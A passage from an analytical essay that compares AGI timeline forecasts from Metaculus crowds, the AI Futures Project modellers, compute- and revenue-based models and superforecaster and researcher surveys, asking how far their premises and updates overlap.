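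The crowd is connected more loosely, through the kind of people who join it. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus' AGI forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. The AI Digest survey recruited mainly through X and an AI newsletter, and half of its participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. People who follow the same news may make the same mistakes even if they never speak. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives similar models and training as common reasons why experts' information overlaps.

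Some forecasters read each other's dates. The AI Futures Project cited the combined Metaculus and Manifold forecast in the post that introduced its model. Lifland has said that in mid-2024 he moved his date earlier, partly because he was spending time around people with earlier dates.

Influence could also run from *AI 2027* to the crowds. In June 2025 Metaculus opened a tournament on the scenario's claims (ChristianWilliams 2025, *Forecast AI 2027*), and the *AI 2027* team gave input on the questions. By August, Metaculus had put a link to "AI 2027" in the menu above the general AI question. Manifold users also bet on the scenario. In *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, they gave a 48% chance that AI would be able to do everything a computer-science degree teaches.

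None of this shows that forecasters copied the date in *AI 2027*. During the months when the scenario was most prominent on Metaculus, the crowd's date for general AI moved later, away from 2027. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the page had 650 comments, and counting those that cite METR or *AI 2027* would provide better evidence than a menu link.

Forecasters can also influence each other, because everyone who opens the question sees the crowd's current date at the top. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, studied this kind of influence on Estimize, a site where users forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more public information gave less weight to what they knew privately. Their own forecasts improved, but the group's average got worse because it included less private knowledge. Experiments that restricted what randomly chosen users could see confirmed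 this, and Estimize then switched to blind forecasting. If AGI forecasters behave the same way, reading METR's work and each other's forecasts makes them better informed individually but makes the crowd less useful as a check on the models.

**Premises.** Most of the models rest on three assumptions:

- current trends will continue, whether in time horizons, compute, software or revenue;
- progress in coding and AI research will carry over to other cognitive work;
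- nobody will deliberately slow AI down for long.

Metaculus forecasters don't have to accept any of these assumptions, but a median in the early 2030s is hard to reach without something like the first two.

For the first assumption, the AI Futures Project offers the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. METR's data began in 2019, so at the end of 2025 the rule supported extending the trend until about 2032. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates for an Automated Coder (AC) fell within that period, though Lifland's was near its end. Lifland's date for TED-AI fell after it. The rule is only a guess about trends in general, and it can't show whether a longer horizon on software tasks brings AI closer to doing other jobs.

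### Did the dates move together?

If the same evidence drives crowd and model forecasts, their dates should usually move in the same direction. The table shows approximate changes in the median dates. The periods are also approximate because the forecasters didn't all update on the same days.

| Period | Metaculus, general AI | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to early 2025 | 2 years earlier | 4 years earlier | 1 year later |
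| Early 2025 to early 2026 | Almost 3 years later | About 4 years later | 2.5 years later |
| Early 2026 to spring or June 2026 | 2 months earlier | 1.5 years earlier | 1.5 years earlier |
| Spring or June to autumn 2026 | Over 2 years earlier | 6 months earlier (AC) | Over 6 months earlier (AC) |

Lifland's forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's in all four periods, and Kokotajlo's did in three. If each direction were a coin toss, all four would match one time in 16. But four periods is a small sample, and dividing the record at its turning points may make the match look better.

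The sizes of the forecast changes are more informative than their directions. In spring 2026, METR's shorter doubling time helped move both modellers' forecasts by a year and a half, while the Metaculus crowd's forecast hardly moved. The crowd made a large change months later. If its forecasters had simply been converting METR's chart into a date, they should have reacted sooner.

The reasons for changing forecasts also differed. In 2025 Lifland and Kokotajlo moved to later dates largely because they had corrected their models. A programming error in one of those models would give Metaculus users a reason to change their dates only if they had been relying on that model. The crowd also moved to later dates in 2025, and much of the change seems to have happened within three weeks. The median for general AI was July 2032 on 9 August and August 2033 in the copy that Metaculus served at the end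 of the month. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Kokotajlo moved his own median to the end of 2029, so we can't tell from the timing whether the crowd was reacting to the technology or to other forecasters. The median could also have moved because different people were forecasting, even if nobody changed their mind.

The changes in the forecasts are therefore consistent with the crowd and the modellers responding to some of the same news at different speeds. They are weak evidence that one group copied the other. They also don't show whether the shared assumptions are correct, because people who wrongly expect a trend to continue will still react to each new data point.

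### What models without time horizons have in common

A flaw in METR's tests could make every date based on time horizons unreliable. Several methods don't use time horizons, and their dates at the end of 2025 and in early 2026 were still close together.

| Method | What counts as arrival | What must keep growing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's model | AI does 99% of AI research and development | Compute and software efficiency | 2032 |
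| GATE | Training compute reaches a level based on the brain | Compute, software and investment | 2034 |
| Full Takeoff Model with newer data | Training compute reaches a level based on the brain | Compute, software and investment | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Revenue extrapolation | AI revenue matches the size of the world economy | Revenue of the leading companies | End of 2031 |

The similar dates from these four methods support a forecast of AGI in the early 2030s. The brain, the world economy and the share of research that AI can do are very different standards, and none of them uses METR's tasks, so an error in how METR times people or scores AI systems can't explain the agreement.

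But growth this fast also makes different standards produce similar dates. The AI Futures Project stops its revenue extrapolation at $100 trillion a year, but admits it's unclear what revenue would count as AGI. Stopping at $10 trillion brings the date forward by only 20 months, because revenue grows tenfold in that time. Similarly, if effective compute grows by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, changing the compute requirement by a factor of a thousand shifts the date by just over three years. As long as the growth continues, even a bad guess about the standard gives a date near the others. The agreement among these methods is therefore weaker evidence that growth will continue than that the exact standard matters little.

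The growth rates aren't independent either. Kwa acknowledges in his note for METR that he borrowed some of his rates from other timeline models, so his date should count for much less than one extra forecast. GATE is more independent because it takes the growth of investment from economic theory, but it and Davidson's model both use Cotra's training requirement.

Kwa and the AI Futures Project also both assume that companies will struggle to expand compute at the present rate after about 2030. Progress would then be fastest in the years just before that slowdown, which concentrates probability in those years and leaves a long tail of later dates. Two modellers who share this assumption may both get medians near the early 2030s even if they disagree about how AI works.

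### Changing one premise

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The Kwa rows extend the rough calculation, starting from his middle inputs, in which compute grows 2.6-fold and software efficiency fivefold each year.

| Forecast | Changed premise | Date before | Date after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AC (December 2025) | Time horizons grow exponentially, not superexponentially | 2029 | 2034 |
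| Kwa, 99% of AI research | Compute stops growing after 2029, and software progress is unaffected | September 2031 | September 2032 |
| Kwa, 99% of AI research | Compute stops growing after 2029, and software progress falls to half its pace | September 2031 | Spring 2035 |
| Revenue extrapolation | Revenue doubles each year instead of quadrupling | End of 2031 | Spring 2038 |
| Lifland, AC (August 2026) | A 20% chance of a slowdown lasting decades | January 2030 | About January 2033 |
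| Kokotajlo, AC (August 2026) | A 20% chance of a slowdown lasting decades | November 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The second Kwa row is more realistic than the first because researchers need compute to test new software. Halving the pace is only an illustration.

Most of these changes move the date by one to six years. A single false premise could therefore move a 2030 forecast to the mid-2030s, but usually not to 2050. The AI Futures Model is more sensitive, because changing only the parameter for how quickly time-horizon doublings get easier can move its AC date to 2049.

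Premises can also fail together. If investors stop paying for larger data centres, then compute, revenue and software research all slow at once, and changing one row at a time will underestimate the delay. The wide ranges in the published forecasts allow for some of this, but comparing medians does not show it.

The table has no row for the assumption that coding progress carries over to other work, because none of the models represents it in enough detail to vary. A modeller could double the time that the AI Futures Model allows between automated research and general ability, but would have no measurement to justify doubling it rather than multiplying it by ten. This assumption could also affect the forecasts more than any other. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected fairly fast progress on METR's tasks in 2026 and still put AGI at about 2050.

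### Forecasters who share fewer premises

Two older sets of forecasts come from people whom nobody chose for their belief in fast progress.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 33 superforecasters when AGI would arrive, using the same definition as Metaculus' general AI question. Their median answer was a 25% chance by about 2047, according to 80,000 Hours. Metaculus forecasters already gave a 50% chance by 2039 in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the common explanation that the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT can't fully explain their late date. The two crowds used the same definition in the same year, and their forecasts differed by decades because of who took part and what those people knew or believed about AI.

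Samotsvety's forecasts support the same conclusion. Its members also had outstanding records on ordinary questions, but they had studied AI much more closely than the XPT group had, and in 2023 they gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. ChatGPT probably explains some of the gap between the two groups, since Samotsvety had forecast later dates in 2022. The rest could be because its members knew more about AI, or because people who join such a group already think AI is important.

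In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers who had recently published on AI. Their median forecast was a 25% chance by the early 2030s, and a 50% chance by 2047, of machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than people. These researchers know the technology, and there is less reason to suspect that they entered the field expecting AGI soon. Their 25% date is not far from that of the Metaculus crowd, which in 2025 gave a 25% chance by late 2028. The two groups disagree much more about the median and later dates.

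However, some of the researchers' answers are inconsistent. The median researcher gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. An AI that beats people at every task can certainly do that job, so the chance of AI doing the job can't be lower than the chance of it beating people at every task. For "all occupations" the researchers gave a 20% chance by 2079. They may have read the questions differently or not thought about them for long. Either way, neither the 2047 date nor the later ones should be treated as the considered judgment of thousands of experts.

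### Independent doubt or less knowledge?

People outside the circle of AI forecasters may have given later dates because they didn't share its assumptions, which would make their doubt valuable. Or they may have followed AI less closely and missed how fast it was moving.

Past accuracy gives some support to the second reading. In 2022 the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. Their median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys. The XPT superforecasters' predictions about growth in training compute, one of the main inputs to the models, also proved wrong. In Todd's later comparison, superforecasters underestimated AI progress over 18 months by more than AI experts did.

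But ignorance of recent results can't fully explain the late dates that some forecasters gave in 2026, because someone can know those results and doubt that they lead quickly to AGI. By then the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters had seen ChatGPT, reasoning models and coding agents, and their median was still 2047. Superforecasters had moved a long way since 2022, when the XPT group gave only a 25% chance of AGI by about that year, though the two groups and definitions differ.

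The AI Digest survey is the closest test of that kind of doubt, because nearly three quarters of its participants had some professional or academic experience with AI. They forecast the best scores on five benchmarks about a year in advance.

| Benchmark | What AI must do | Score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
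| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The scores in the third column include o3's where it had been tested, but some participants answered before the organisers added them.

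The median forecasts were good, and they were more often too low than too high. Epoch AI compared participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The group was less reliable on broader effects. It gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and 60% and 65% chances to two other increases in risk ratings. All three happened. Answering 50% to each question would have earned a very slightly better Brier score. The participants also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. These results fit the suspicion that people who follow AI closely can predict test scores much better than they can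 predict what the scores will mean for the rest of the world. On the revenue question, though, the participants guessed barely half the true amount, which does not fit the view that they exaggerate AI's usefulness.

Even people who measure AI capabilities have been too cautious in forecasting them. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee reviewed forecasts made on 14 January 2026 for the rest of that year. About a month later, the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

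This record is a good reason to discount late dates that depend on slow progress in software and on benchmarks, but not the late dates of people like Ege Erdil, who expect rapid progress on benchmarks and think it is weak evidence about AGI. In the one survey that compared early and late forecasters who follow AI closely, the early ones had no advantage.
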